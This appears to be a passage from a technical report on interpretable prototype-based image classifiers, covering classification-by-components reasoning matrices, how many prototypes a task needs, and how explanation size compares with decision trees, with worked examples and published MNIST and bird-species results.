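Classification-by-components (CBC) does this. In *Classification-by-Components* (2019), Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues took the idea from the psychologist Irving Biederman, who proposed that people recognise objects by breaking them into simple parts. Their model defines each class by a plan that lists which components must be present and which must be absent. The revised version by Saralajew and colleagues is simpler, so it comes first here.

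It starts with the detection probability $d_k(x)$, the probability that component $k$ is present in the input. Any similarity between 0 and 1 will do, as long as it is 1 when the input equals the component, and the RBF similarity above is the usual choice. Each class also has two learned numbers for every component. The requirement $r_{c,k}$ is the probability that class $c$ needs the component to be present, and $1-r_{c,k}$ is the probability that the class needs it to be absent. The prior $b_{c,k}$ is the component's share in the decision about class $c$, and the priors of each class add up to 1. The output for the class is

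$$p_c(x)=\sum_k b_{c,k}\Big[r_{c,k}\,d_k(x)+(1-r_{c,k})\big(1-d_k(x)\big)\Big].$$

This is like drawing a component at random, with the priors as the probabilities, and checking whether the input agrees with the class's plan. The input agrees if the component should be present and is, or should be absent and is. Each class's output is the probability of agreement, and the network predicts the class with the highest output. The outputs of different classes do not have to add up to 1.

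With five components, each with a prior of 0.2, class B can now require four to be present and the fifth to be absent. An image of A scores 1 for A and 0.8 for B, and an image of B scores 0.8 for A and 1 for B, so the two classes no longer tie.

Saralajew and colleagues call a component "not required" when it has to be absent, but in ordinary English "not required" means optional. A label such as "must be absent" is clearer in a display. A component that really is optional has a prior of 0. A component with a requirement of exactly 0.5 takes up room in the display but adds half its prior to the score whatever the input.

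Multiplying out the formula shows how close CBC is to an RBF network:

$$p_c(x)=\sum_k b_{c,k}(1-r_{c,k})+\sum_k b_{c,k}(2r_{c,k}-1)\,d_k(x).$$

The first sum is a starting score, which the class gets before any component matches. The second is an RBF score with weights between −1 and 1. If an input resembles no component, every class keeps its starting score, and the class that relies most on absences wins. A class with 90 per cent of its prior on absent components would score 0.9 on an image of noise, provided the noise matched none of them. A total of 0.9 could come from components that are present or from components that are absent, so a display should show how much of the score comes from each group.

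### Why the 2019 version could be certain on almost no evidence

The original CBC gave each class three probabilities for every component. The component could count by its presence ($r^+$), count by its absence ($r^-$), or not matter ($r^0$), and the three added up to 1. The output was

$$p_c(x)=\frac{\sum_k\big[r^+_{c,k}\,d_k(x)+r^-_{c,k}\,(1-d_k(x))\big]}{\sum_k\big[r^+_{c,k}+r^-_{c,k}\big]}.$$

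Suppose only one component matters for a class, and it is detected with probability 1. If $r^+$ is 0.9 and $r^0$ is 0.1, the output is 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1. If $r^+$ is 0.001 and $r^0$ is 0.999, the output is 0.001 divided by 0.001, which is also 1. In the second case the model is certain of the class, even though the display shows the only relevant component as 99.9 per cent irrelevant.

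Saralajew and colleagues explain that multiplying all the $r^+$ and $r^-$ of a class by the same factor doesn't change the output, as long as every probability stays within its permitted range. Very different sets of numbers can therefore produce the same decisions, and they attribute the original version's tendency to settle on poor solutions during training to this. The revision removes the third probability and lets each class learn its own priors. If only one component matters, its prior must now be 1. If its prior were only 0.001, the remaining 0.999 would have to go to other components, and if the class required those to be present and they weren't, the output would be 0.001.

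Dividing the old $r^+$ and $r^-$ by the denominator makes them add up to 1 over all components, as the revised version's reasoning weights do. The two versions can therefore make the same decisions if they have the same components and detection probabilities. Anyone with an old model can correct its display by printing the divided numbers. The revised version's higher accuracy on MNIST, 87.4 per cent compared with 81.8, probably results from easier training, which would fit the researchers' explanation.

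### The reasoning matrix

Saralajew and colleagues display the reasoning weights of a class as a matrix. Each component has a column under its picture, with $b_{c,k}\,r_{c,k}$ in the row for presence and $b_{c,k}(1-r_{c,k})$ in the row for absence. In the revised version the whole matrix adds up to 100 per cent, so an entry of 30 per cent is always a bigger part of the decision than one of 10 per cent. In the 2019 version each column added up to 100 per cent, so the entries showed much less about the relative importance of components.

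The matrix can contain information that no picture of a prototype shows. In one of their MNIST experiments, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues gave a network nine components for the ten digits, and every digit except the 1 ended up with a component that resembled it. For the 1, the matrix had weak entries for the presence of four components and a strong entry for the absence of the component that looked like an 8, so the network identified a 1 mainly by its not looking like an 8. This makes some sense, because an 8 consists entirely of curves and covers the most pixels, while a 1 has no curves and covers the fewest. The network compared images through a small deep feature extractor, so a reader could follow the rule but not the similarities it used.

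For a single decision, one can extend the matrix by the detection probabilities of the input. Here is an invented example for the class "seven", with the matrix turned on its side:

| Component | Must be present | Must be absent | Detection probability | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right corner | 50% | 0% | 0.9 | 45% | 5% |
| Circle | 0% | 30% | 0.2 | 24% | 6% |
| Bottom stroke | 5% | 15% | 0.1 | 14% | 6% |
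| Total | 55% | 45% | | 83% | 17% |

The two columns of requirements are the same for every image, and the other columns are specific to this one. The output for "seven" is 0.83, and the disagreement column breaks down the 0.17 by which it falls short of 1. When the model makes a mistake, one can print the table for the correct class and look for the largest disagreement.

Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues used the disagreements to find out how a deliberately altered image had fooled a network. The original image was a 4, and the network had given it a perfect score. The network's plan for a 4 was a corner on the left and no stroke at the top or bottom. The plan for a 9 was much the same but included a stroke at the top. The attack had brightened a few pixels where the top stroke of a 9 would be. These pixels showed up as disagreement with the 4 and agreement with the 9, and the image now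 scored as both digits.

The matrix is easiest to read if the largest entries come first and the zeros are left out. In the revised version, many entries are close to zero, although Saralajew and colleagues did not train for this. They say this happens because a class can reach an output of 1 only if its requirements are all-or-nothing. But a model needs at least one matrix for each class, so the number of entries can grow much faster than the number of prototype images.

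### Two ways to write a seven

The patch model for MNIST separates American sevens from European ones. A reader who saw only its 20 patches, without the matrix, could not tell which ones make a seven.

Saralajew and colleagues gave every class two matrices, each with its own priors and requirements. A class's score is the higher of the two outputs, so an image has to fit only one matrix. Without any labels for style, training separated sevens with a crossbar from those without, because a single matrix would have had to treat the crossbar as optional.

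The matrix for the American seven requires a patch showing the upper right corner to be present and two patches that look like circles to be absent. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that requiring their absence prevents confusion with a nine, which can have a similar corner but also has a loop. The matrix for the European seven requires three patches to be present: a cross for the bar through the middle, the end of a line on the left, and a shape like an upside-down T. It also counts curved parts as evidence against the digit.

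Absent patches are awkward to display because they have no position in the image. The network still computes a best match for each circle, and in a seven that will be whichever stroke looks most like part of a circle. Saralajew and colleagues draw a green box around the match if the patch should be present and a red one if it should be absent. A reader could easily take the red box to mean that the network found something there, when even the best match was poor. It would be clearer to show the circle crossed out beside the image, with its detection probability, and to draw a box only if the match was good enough to count against the class.

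The display should also make clear that the rule does not use position. An "upper right corner" therefore refers only to the corner's shape, which would count just as much at the bottom left. Saralajew and colleagues list spatial information among the things they would like to add.

### What the constraints cost

Saralajew and colleagues trained each kind of model five times on MNIST, with 20 components (or two prototypes per digit for GLVQ) and the squared Euclidean distance. These are the average accuracies:

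| Model | Rule | Own temperature for each component | One shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF network | Free weights | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| Revised CBC | Presence and absence, total fixed at 1 | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| Original CBC | Presence, absence or no importance | 81.8% | 80.1% |
| GLVQ | Nearest prototype wins | 80.5% | 80.5% (has no temperature) |
| Positive reasoning only | Presence only, total fixed at 1 | 77.3% | 74.1% |

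On these figures, readable weights lower accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and CBC is about 7 points more accurate than the simple winner-takes-all rule. The tangent distance raises the accuracy of all these models, but the free RBF network remains the most accurate.

CBC does not always outperform GLVQ. With the ordinary Euclidean distance instead of the squared one, and a separate temperature for each component, CBC reached only 77.6 per cent and GLVQ reached 79.5. Saralajew and colleagues put this down to components that diverged during training.

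The researchers attribute the 10-point gap between CBC and positive reasoning to negative reasoning. But they also trained the two models differently. They trained CBC to maximise the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, and the positive model with cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a model gives to the correct class. When they trained both with a loss designed to make them robust to small changes in the input, CBC reached 87.8 per cent and the positive model 85.8. This 2-point gap is a more cautious estimate of what negative reasoning contributes on MNIST.

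A good part of the accuracy apparently lost by keeping the weights readable seems to be due to training. With one shared temperature and a version of the same loss that puts more weight on correcting mistakes, CBC reached 92.5 per cent accuracy and the positive model 91.7, about the same as the free RBF network. However, CBC was then less robust to deliberate changes to the images. At a strength of 1 in Euclidean distance, it classified 54.2 per cent correctly, compared with 61.2 per cent for the RBF network.

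Positive reasoning with weights that add up to 1 does much worse on harder problems. On the CUB birds, a deep network of this kind classified only 28.6 per cent of the images correctly, while PIPNet, whose positive weights need not add up to 1, reached 84.3 per cent and the deep CBC 87.8 per cent. Many bird species share most of their visible features, so ties like the one between classes A and B are probably common. A model can avoid these ties with unequal weights or with negative reasoning. The advantage of negative reasoning is that the reader can compare the weights of different classes.

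### Whether people find negative reasoning natural

The term "negative reasoning" has two meanings in this field. In ProtoPNet, which *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced, each prototype starts training with a weight of 1 to its own class and −0.5 to every other class, so a bird that resembles one species' prototype loses points for the other species. In CBC, the term means that the absence of a component adds points.

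If a component with a prior of 0.2, such as a circle, must be absent, it contributes 0.2(1 − d), or 0.2 − 0.2d. The display can say that the class earns up to 0.2 points for the circle's absence, or that it starts with 0.2 points and loses them if a circle is present. A builder can choose whichever description readers understand better, as long as the display includes the starting score.

According to Saralajew and colleagues, the inventors of ProtoPNet do not consider negative reasoning intuitive for people. Chen and colleagues modelled ProtoPNet on the way experts explain a classification, such as a radiologist who compares a suspected tumour with typical images of tumours. Such explanations point to things one can see. MedicalPatchNet similarly explains that PIPNet bans negative weights to keep the model close to reasoning from cases.

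An explanation can also list too many absences to be useful. When Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues trained a CBC with 5,000 components on ImageNet, each class on average strongly required about five components to be present and 2,782 to be absent. They suspect that the absences separate the classes roughly and the few present components refine the result. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) raises a related concern that NP-ProtoPNet, which also counts absent prototypes, may choose a class because it rules out the others with high confidence, even though the input only mildly resembles the chosen class.

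Saralajew and colleagues, by contrast, cite research in cognitive science on when people rationally treat the absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Their deep CBC identified a vermilion flycatcher in a way that would make sense to a birdwatcher, partly by its thin, pointed beak and partly by the absence of the broad beak of a cardinal, which is also red. In another example, the presence of a pattern of smooth throat feathers was evidence for the fish crow, and the absence of the same pattern was evidence for the common raven.

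These examples come from the models' designers, so they don't show how well readers cope with a reasoning matrix. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) points out that people may understand the prototypes and their similarity to the input but still not understand the final decision, so the rule needs to be tested separately.

The disagreement may be mostly about which absences to show, and how many. "No broad beak" is informative because a red bird could well be a cardinal, and "no circle" is informative because a seven can look like a nine. If nobody would expect a component to be present, its absence explains nothing, even if it has a large weight. The display can therefore name, next to each absent component, the most similar class that requires it, as in "no circle, unlike a nine". The matrices already contain this information, because a component that must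 be absent for one digit will usually be in the "must be present" row of another.

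## How many prototypes a task needs

Under the winner-takes-all rule, every class needs at least one prototype, because a class without one can never win. One per class was enough for Sato and Yamada's Chinese characters, probably because printed copies of a character hardly vary. Handwritten digits have only ten classes, but an accurate nearest-prototype model of them can need thousands of prototypes.

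The border between two prototypes is a straight line, or a flat plane if there are more than two features. The region assigned to a single prototype therefore has straight sides and no dents, so if two inputs lie in it, every point on the line between them does too. A class needs several prototypes if no such region can contain all its examples and exclude those of other classes.

### Several forms within a class

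Suppose a blood value is normal between 3 and 7 and abnormal outside that range. One prototype per class gives only one border, so the model gets either the low values or the high ones wrong. A second abnormal prototype solves this. With the normal prototype at 5 and the abnormal ones at 1 and 9, the borders fall at 3 and 7. *Bounds for the VC Dimension of 1NN Prototype Sets* (2019) uses the same construction in two dimensions, where one class has a prototype halfway between two parallel borders and the other has a prototype at its mirror image across each border.

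Accuracy requires separate prototypes for two forms of the same class only if another class lies between them. Sevens with and without a crossbar could share one prototype, their average, as long as no other digit looked much like it. But averaging blurs the picture, so a builder who wants clear pictures may need more prototypes than accuracy requires.

Some classes vary much more than others. Bien and Tibshirani's most accurate set of prototypes for postcode digits included 661 of the 731 twos and 493 of the 1,194 zeros, but only 101 of the 645 sevens and seven of the 1,005 ones. People write ones in much the same way, and the average distance between two ones was less than half the average for any other digit. The proportions also depend on the method, which draws a ball of the same radius around every prototype, so a more spread-out class gets more prototypes. Giving every digit the same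 number would probably leave the ones with more than they need and the twos with too few.

### Curved borders

A curved border has to be built from straight pieces, and the number of pieces can grow quickly. Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2020), in *Optimal 1-NN Prototypes for Pathological Geometries*, worked out how many prototypes are needed when each class is one of a set of concentric circles with radii 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the centre is a class with a single point. The prototypes are spaced evenly on the circles.

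On each circle, the points most at risk are those midway between two neighbouring prototypes. With $n$ prototypes on the circle of radius $t$, the distance from such a point to the nearest prototype of its own class is

$$2t\,\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2n}\right).$$

A prototype on the next circle can be as close as 1 to a point if it lies at the same angle. On the circle of radius 3, nine prototypes leave some points 1.04 from the nearest one, so those points could be assigned to the next circle. Ten prototypes reduce that distance to 0.94, so every point is closest to a prototype on its own circle.

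The circle of radius $t$ needs about $\pi t$ prototypes, because it is $2\pi t$ long and each prototype protects a length of 1 on either side. Rounding up for each circle gives 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 prototypes for the first five, and 178 in total for the first ten. Sucholutsky and Schonlau also ran a computer search that worked outwards from the centre, trying different rotations of each circle, and found almost the same numbers.

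These numbers apply when larger circles get more prototypes. Some prototypes on neighbouring circles then come close to the worst position, however one rotates them. If every circle has the same number, the prototypes can instead line up along straight lines from the centre. The border between two circles is then a regular polygon halfway between them, which only has to stay inside the outer circle. Sucholutsky and Schonlau's formula for this case gives about $\pi\sqrt{N}$ prototypes per circle for $N$ circles. Ten circles therefore need ten each, or 100 in total instead of 178.

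The minimum therefore depends heavily on where the prototypes are, and training may not find the best arrangement. On these circles, the common methods for generating prototypes failed to find any adequate set. Real classes are not circles, but the number of prototypes they need probably grows for much the same reason. Doubling all the radii, including the gaps, leaves the number needed unchanged. The number depends instead on how long and curved a border is compared with the gap between the classes, so two classes that nearly touch along a long, winding border need many prototypes.

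The number of prototypes needed also depends on the decision rule. In an earlier paper, *'Less Than One'-Shot Learning* (2020), the same researchers let each prototype belong partly to several classes, and five prototypes separated six circles. This uses fewer than one prototype per class, but a reader can no longer say which class a prototype stands for.

### Accuracy against number

The table compares published results for point prototypes on three sets of images. MNIST and the postcode set contain handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The third column shows how many numbers it takes to store the prototypes.

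| Data and model | Prototypes | Numbers stored | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GLVQ | 20 | 15,680 | 80.5% |
| MNIST, prototypes trained for robustness | 4,000 | 3.1 million | 97.3% |
| MNIST, every training image | 60,000 | 47 million | 96.9% |
| Postcode digits, selected images (tangent distance) | 3,372 | 0.9 million | 97.5% |
| Postcode digits, every training image (tangent distance) | 7,291 | 1.9 million | 96.9% |
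| CIFAR-10, GLVQ | 1,280 | 3.9 million | 48.6% |

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) trained the 4,000 prototypes, 400 for each digit, in a few hours on a laptop. Their error was 2.7 per cent, about a seventh of the 19.5 per cent that Saralajew and colleagues got with 20 prototypes, but they used 200 times as many prototypes. If each halving of the error between these two results multiplied the number of prototypes by the same factor, that factor would be about six.

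This comparison is only a rough guide, because the two models differ in more than size. Voráček and Hein trained theirs to maximise the smallest change that would make an image switch class. Saralajew and colleagues used the ordinary GLVQ loss and random starting positions, so 20 well-placed prototypes might do better than 80.5 per cent.

More prototypes can also make a model worse. Using every MNIST training image as a prototype gave slightly lower accuracy than using the 4,000 learned ones, and the same was true for the postcode digits. The MNIST model with every training image was also much easier to fool. When an attacker could change each test image by up to 1.58 in Euclidean distance, it classified only 47.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with 73.0 per cent for the learned prototypes. A likely reason is that an odd or mislabelled training image determines how nearby inputs are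 classified, and no training step can move it away.

Bien and Tibshirani added their prototypes one at a time. After the first 458, each prototype covered only one new training image, itself. These 2,914 later prototypes make up 86 per cent of the final set. They still lowered the test error, but a reader learns little from them because they are a long list of exceptions.

The builder can decide in advance whether to include such exceptions by setting the penalty for adding a prototype. The method counts the images of the right class that a new prototype would newly cover, subtracts the images of other classes inside its ball, and adds the prototype only if the result exceeds the penalty. Bien and Tibshirani generally set the penalty at 1 divided by the number of training images, so almost any gain was enough. With a penalty above 1, the method would not have added the exceptions.

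Even with 128 prototypes per class, a GLVQ model classified fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann trained the model for *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, and Voráček and Hein later tested it. Voráček and Hein consider pixel distances unsuitable for such images. Their own model reached 80.3 per cent accuracy, but it computes distances with a deep network and so is no longer shallow. When accuracy stays low despite many prototypes, the distance measure is probably the cause.

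### What the prototypes take up

Each prototype contains as many numbers as an input, so additional prototypes are large when the inputs are detailed. Networks usually process ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers per photograph. One prototype for each of the 1,000 classes therefore takes about 150 million numbers, compared with 26 million for a ResNet50.

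At four bytes per number, the prototypes take up about 600 megabytes and the ResNet50 about 100. A modern computer can easily store either, but one prototype per class would almost certainly be too few, since photographs of a dog or a chair vary far more than handwritten digits do. With 400 per class, as in the large MNIST model, the prototypes would contain 60 billion numbers and take up about 240 gigabytes.

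A ResNet50 grows much more slowly with the number of classes than a prototype network with class-specific prototypes, because its classes share nearly all its parameters. Each new class adds about 2,000 parameters to the ResNet50's last layer, while it adds at least 150,528 to the prototype network, which can't reuse any of them for the next class.

### Why a larger model may not use its capacity

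A model may use fewer prototypes than its builder gave it. Saralajew and colleagues report that very large shallow models were hard to train, especially with their robustness loss. Components often converged to the same point. In other cases, classes with several reasoning vectors (the sets of weights shown in the reasoning matrices) did not use all of them.

Duplicate prototypes add nothing to a model. Under winner-takes-all, adding a second prototype at the same point doesn't move any decision border. In CBC, two identical components that must both be present, with priors of 0.1 and 0.2, have the same effect as one with a prior of 0.3.

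Copies probably arise because training pulls two components that both resemble a zero towards the same zeros, and nothing keeps them apart. Saralajew and colleagues trained their models with a single loss term, which doesn't penalise repetition. They see using a single term as an advantage because there are no others to balance, but they leave finding a way to prevent components from converging to future work.

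A prototype can also go unused because training never moves it. GLVQ moves only the nearest prototypes, so a prototype stays where it is if it starts too far from the data to ever be the nearest of its class.

Reasoning vectors can fail in a similar way, since a class with two of them takes the higher of their two outputs. Suppose one vector for the digit seven initially outputs 0.6 on every seven, and the other outputs 0.5. Training on sevens then updates only the first vector, and the gap between their outputs grows. If crossbars are common in the data, the first vector has to represent sevens both with and without them, while the second is unused.

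Temperatures cause a different problem. With the RBF similarity $\exp(-d^2/\sigma)$, an example pulls on a component in proportion to the similarity divided by the temperature $\sigma$. For an example at a squared distance of 58, a temperature of 58 gives a similarity of 0.37. If training lowers the temperature to 5.8, the similarity drops to 0.00005 and the pull becomes about 800 times weaker. The component then practically stops learning, wherever it is.

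Some components in Saralajew and colleagues' models stopped learning too early when each had its own trainable temperature. The researchers set the initial temperature so that a distance one standard deviation above the average gives a small similarity, such as 0.01. On MNIST, this temperature was 58. Some components still diverged, so they suspect that the rule is too simple. Using a single temperature for all components at least prevents one of them from dropping out on its own.

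Their results with deep models are another reason not to judge a model by its number of components. On the CUB bird photographs, a model with 2,000 components was 83.3 per cent accurate, and one with 768 was 87.8 per cent accurate. The two used different deep networks, so this doesn't prove that the extra components did harm. But the larger model rarely used negative reasoning, and many of its components seemed to represent little more than patches of colour.

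### Choosing the number

The geometric results don't give a number for real data, where nobody knows the exact shape of the classes. A builder has to find it by trial:

1. Keep some labelled examples out of training to compare model sizes, and a separate test set for the end, so that the final figure is not just the best of many tries.
2. Start with one prototype per class, or one per form if an expert can name the forms. Then double the number and train again.
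3. Train each size several times from different starting positions. Over five runs on MNIST, the accuracy of the original CBC had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so a gain of one point between two sizes would have meant little.
4. After each run, count the prototypes that are distinct and in use. Two prototypes of a class are suspect if they are closer together than its training examples usually are to their nearest neighbours. To confirm that they are copies, merge them and see if any predictions on the held-out examples change. In CBC, the merged component gets the sum of both sets of reasoning weights. A prototype that wins no held-out examples is not in use.
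5. Choose the smallest model whose held-out accuracy is about as good as the best, allowing for the variation between runs.

The count in step 4 can change what the accuracy figures mean. Here is an invented set of results for ten classes:

| Prototypes trained | Distinct and in use | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 20 | 86% |
| 40 | 37 | 90% |
| 80 | 42 | 90% |

Going by accuracy alone, 40 prototypes are enough. But only 42 prototypes in the 80-prototype model did anything, so this run doesn't show whether 80 different prototypes would be better. Retraining from better starting positions, such as the averages of groups of similar training examples, would test this. If accuracy stays at 90 per cent with nearly 80 distinct prototypes, the smaller model is the right choice.

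Doubling the number of prototypes for every class is wasteful if a few classes cause most of the errors. GLVQ needs the number for each class to be fixed before training, but it can differ between classes. Once the first few runs show which classes the model confuses, later runs can add prototypes to those classes only.

Accuracy may keep rising long after there are too many prototypes to look through, as it did with the postcode digits. A builder who wants people to be able to read the model can borrow the idea of a penalty per prototype. With a penalty of five mistakes per prototype, going from 40 prototypes to 80 would have to correct at least 200 more of 1,000 held-out examples. In the invented results, the model with 40 prototypes makes only about 100 mistakes, so doubling the number could not correct enough of them to justify the penalty.

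## How much there is to read as the model grows, compared with decision trees

A person may need to know a whole prototype network, for example to approve it for hospital use, or only to follow one of its decisions. These can take very different amounts of reading. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, therefore distinguish between a global explanation, which shows the full model, and a local one, which shows the model's reasoning for one image. *Global explanation size* is how much a person must read to know the whole model, and *local explanation size* is how much they must read to follow one decision.

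Researchers usually measure size by counting prototypes, but Nauta and Seifert warn against relying on this count alone. In their example, a classifier that detects whether a photograph contains a sun or a dog would be smallest with a single prototype that responds to both, but easier to understand with two separate prototypes. The count can also overstate how much there is to read. In ProtoPNet, more than 200 prototypes were identical or looked alike, and a reader learns little from the copies.

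### Counting pictures and weights

Under the winner-takes-all rule, a model with $K$ prototypes gives the reader $K$ pictures, each with a class label. Classification-by-components (CBC) adds one or more reasoning vectors per class, each with a presence weight and an absence weight for every component. With $K$ components, $C$ classes and $m$ reasoning vectors per class, the reader faces $K$ pictures and

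$$2KCm$$

weights. The MNIST model trained by Saralajew and colleagues has 20 components, ten classes and two reasoning vectors per class, which makes 20 pictures and 800 weights.

The table shows how the amount to read grows with the number of classes if the model keeps two components and two reasoning vectors per class. The figures are calculated, not measured on trained models.

| Classes | Pictures | All weights | Net weights and starting scores | Weights if each vector uses only five |
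|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 800 | 420 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 80,000 | 40,200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000,000 | 4,002,000 | 10,000 |

With 100 times as many classes, there are 100 times as many pictures but 10,000 times as many weights, because every class has weights for every component. A person could look through 2,000 pictures in an afternoon but would not read 8 million weights.

A display can roughly halve the number of weights, without losing any of the calculation, by combining each pair of presence and absence weights into one net weight. In the earlier formula for CBC, a class's score is a starting score plus the sum of each similarity times its net weight. For example, a presence weight of 5 per cent and an absence weight of 15 per cent add 15 points to the starting score and become a net weight of −10. The fourth column of the table gives how many numbers are left after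 this step, which still grows with the square of the number of classes.

Sparsity makes a much bigger difference. If each reasoning vector relied on only five weights regardless of model size, the total to read would grow in proportion to the number of classes, reaching 10,000 for 1,000 classes. With one weight per vector, where CBC reduces to GLVQ, the MNIST model has only 20 weights that matter.

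Large models may not be this sparse. The 2019 CBC for ImageNet had almost 2,800 strong weights per class, or about 2.8 million over 1,000 classes, and nearly all of them were for absent components.

Small weights also aren't zero, because Saralajew and colleagues calculate the weights with the softmax function, which makes them all positive. In a model with 2,000 components, each vector has 4,000 weights. If a display shows only the ten largest and the other 3,990 average 0.00005, the hidden weights make up about a fifth of the total.

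A builder can check whether the hidden weights could change a decision. The network multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1, so the hidden weights can add at most their total to a score. Suppose the winning class scores 0.70 on the displayed weights alone, and its closest rival scores 0.45 and has hidden weights that total 0.20. The rival can reach at most 0.65, so the hidden weights can't put it ahead. Printing the hidden total next to each matrix would let readers do this check too.

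Similar classes may take less reading than the count suggests. Saralajew and colleagues measured how much the importance of the components differed between species in their deep model for birds. The difference was 1.1 between the black-footed albatross and the Laysan albatross, but 5.1 and 4.4 between the black-footed albatross and two species of auklet. Someone who has read the weights for one albatross therefore already knows much about which components matter for the other.

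### What makes a decision tree large

In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) describe a decision tree as a hierarchy of nodes. The input starts at the root, each test sends it down a branch, and the leaf it reaches gives the class. In the usual kind of tree, each test compares one feature with a threshold.

Their example uses synthetic data to diagnose Covid-19 from two measurements, each scaled so that 0 is the average. One patient has a carbon monoxide level of 0.064 and a lung capacity of −1.568. The decision tree tests whether carbon monoxide is at most 0.324 and lung capacity is at most −1.02. Both are, so the patient reaches a leaf labelled "No Covid".

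The global size of a tree is its number of leaves, since each leaf stands for one rule. The local size is the number of tests on the path to one leaf. The length of the longest path is the tree's *depth*, which is the most tests a reader has to check for one decision.

### Reading the whole model

The comparison Saralajew and colleagues draw with decision trees works well for a reader who wants to know the whole model. A tree whose tests each have two outcomes has one fewer test than it has leaves, so a tree with 2,048 leaves has 2,047 tests. A winner-takes-all model with 2,000 prototypes has about as many parts, and doubling the size of either model doubles the amount to read.

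A decision tree quickly becomes too large to fit on one page. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024) limits its trees to a depth of four, partly because a tree of that depth fits on a sheet of A4 paper. Such a tree has at most 16 leaves, so at that density a tree with 2,048 leaves would need at least 128 sheets. By comparison, 2,000 prototype pictures, each two centimetres square, would fit on about 15 sheets.

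The prototype images take up less space than a decision tree because they leave the reader more to work out. They show what each class typically looks like but not the exact boundaries between classes, which a tree specifies without showing any typical examples.

Keeping a tree small doesn't always reduce its accuracy much. Nemecek and colleagues used trees to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, based on COMPAS, a table of data about defendants. An ordinary tree of depth four was a little under 67 per cent accurate, while XGBoost, which combines many trees, was a little over 68 per cent accurate. But on MNIST, the 20-prototype GLVQ model was far less accurate than the one with 4,000 prototypes. How large a model has to be depends on the data as well as the type of model.

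Decision trees and prototype networks also suit different data. Guidotti and colleagues point out that a feature in a table, such as age, usually means something by itself, while a pixel means something only as part of a shape. A tree that tests single pixels may therefore have short paths that are meaningless to the reader, but a picture of a prototype combines hundreds of pixels into something recognisable.

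### Following one decision

The comparison with trees no longer holds when a reader wants to follow a single decision. A balanced tree with 2,048 leaves has 11 tests on every path, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. Each test involves one feature, and the reader can ignore the other branches. Doubling the number of leaves adds one test to each path.

Readers can ignore the branches of a decision tree that an input doesn't follow, but a winner-takes-all decision depends on prototypes from every class. Suppose there are 1,000 classes with two prototypes each, and the input is nearest to a prototype of class A. The other prototype of class A makes no difference to the decision, but all 1,998 prototypes of other classes must be farther away. Doubling the number of prototypes roughly doubles the number of comparisons.

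For models that compare an input with stored examples, Guidotti and colleagues instead measure local complexity by the number of retrieved neighbours. By that measure, a winner-takes-all decision has a size of 1 and looks simpler than the tree's 11 tests. This is reasonable if the reader trusts the software to have found the nearest prototype. A reader who wants to check must also know that no other prototype was nearer, which requires the other 1,998 comparisons.

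Each comparison comes down to a linear inequality, meaning that the features appear only in a weighted sum. Let $w$ be the nearest prototype and $v$ a prototype of another class. The input $x$ is nearer to $w$ if

$$\sum_j (x_j-w_j)^2 < \sum_j (x_j-v_j)^2 .$$

Multiplying out the brackets puts the same $x_j^2$ on both sides, so these terms cancel and leave

$$2\sum_j (v_j-w_j)\,x_j < \sum_j (v_j^2-w_j^2).$$

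The right-hand side is a fixed number for each pair of prototypes. The left-hand side multiplies every feature by twice the difference between the two prototypes on that feature.

The small example from the start of the report had prototypes A1 at (1, 1), A2 at (1, 4) and B1 at (4, 1). For A1 against B1, the inequality is $6x_1 < 15$, or $x_1 < 2.5$. This has the same form as a test in a decision tree, because the two prototypes differ on only one feature. For A2 against B1, it is $6x_1 - 6x_2 < 0$, or $x_1 < x_2$, which involves both features.

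Two image prototypes usually differ in most of their pixels, so a single comparison on MNIST can have up to 784 terms. At that image size, a model with 1,998 comparisons per decision would have almost 1.6 million terms, whereas the tree has 11 thresholds. Each comparison is as large as a linear classifier with one weight per feature, and Guidotti and colleagues measure such classifiers by their number of nonzero weights.

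For each comparison, the software can colour each pixel by how much it favours $w$ over $v$, so that the reader looks at one picture instead of 784 terms, but there would still be 1,998 pictures to look at.

The inequality stays linear when features have relevance weights, as long as all prototypes share the same weights. With the tangent distance, it is generally not linear, because the distance to each plane ignores different directions and the squared terms no longer cancel. The borders are then curved, and the features no longer have fixed weights.

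CBC doesn't shorten the local explanation either. With 1,000 classes and two reasoning vectors each, the winning class must score higher than the 1,998 vectors of the other classes, and each comparison is a weighted sum of similarities to up to 2,000 components. Sparse weights would shorten these sums without reducing how many there are.

### When prototypes are shorter than a tree

The tree's advantage relies on borders that each depend on a single feature. One comparison between two prototypes can exactly reproduce the diagonal border $x_1 = x_2$ across a square, but a tree can only approximate it with a staircase of single-feature splits.

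Suppose the tree cuts the square into 25 equal strips along the first feature and then divides each strip once on the second. It has 50 leaves and needs up to six tests per decision, but it still misclassifies 1 per cent of the square. Adding leaves makes the steps in its boundary smaller but never removes them. A tree and a prototype model with the same number of parts can differ a lot in accuracy, so a fair comparison needs models that are about equally accurate on the same data.

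### When a few comparisons are enough

Readers often have a narrower question than why the input belongs to class A, such as why the model chose a crow and not a raven. With two prototypes per class, answering this takes two comparisons, one with each raven prototype. The reader can skip the other 1,996 comparisons, which involve other birds.

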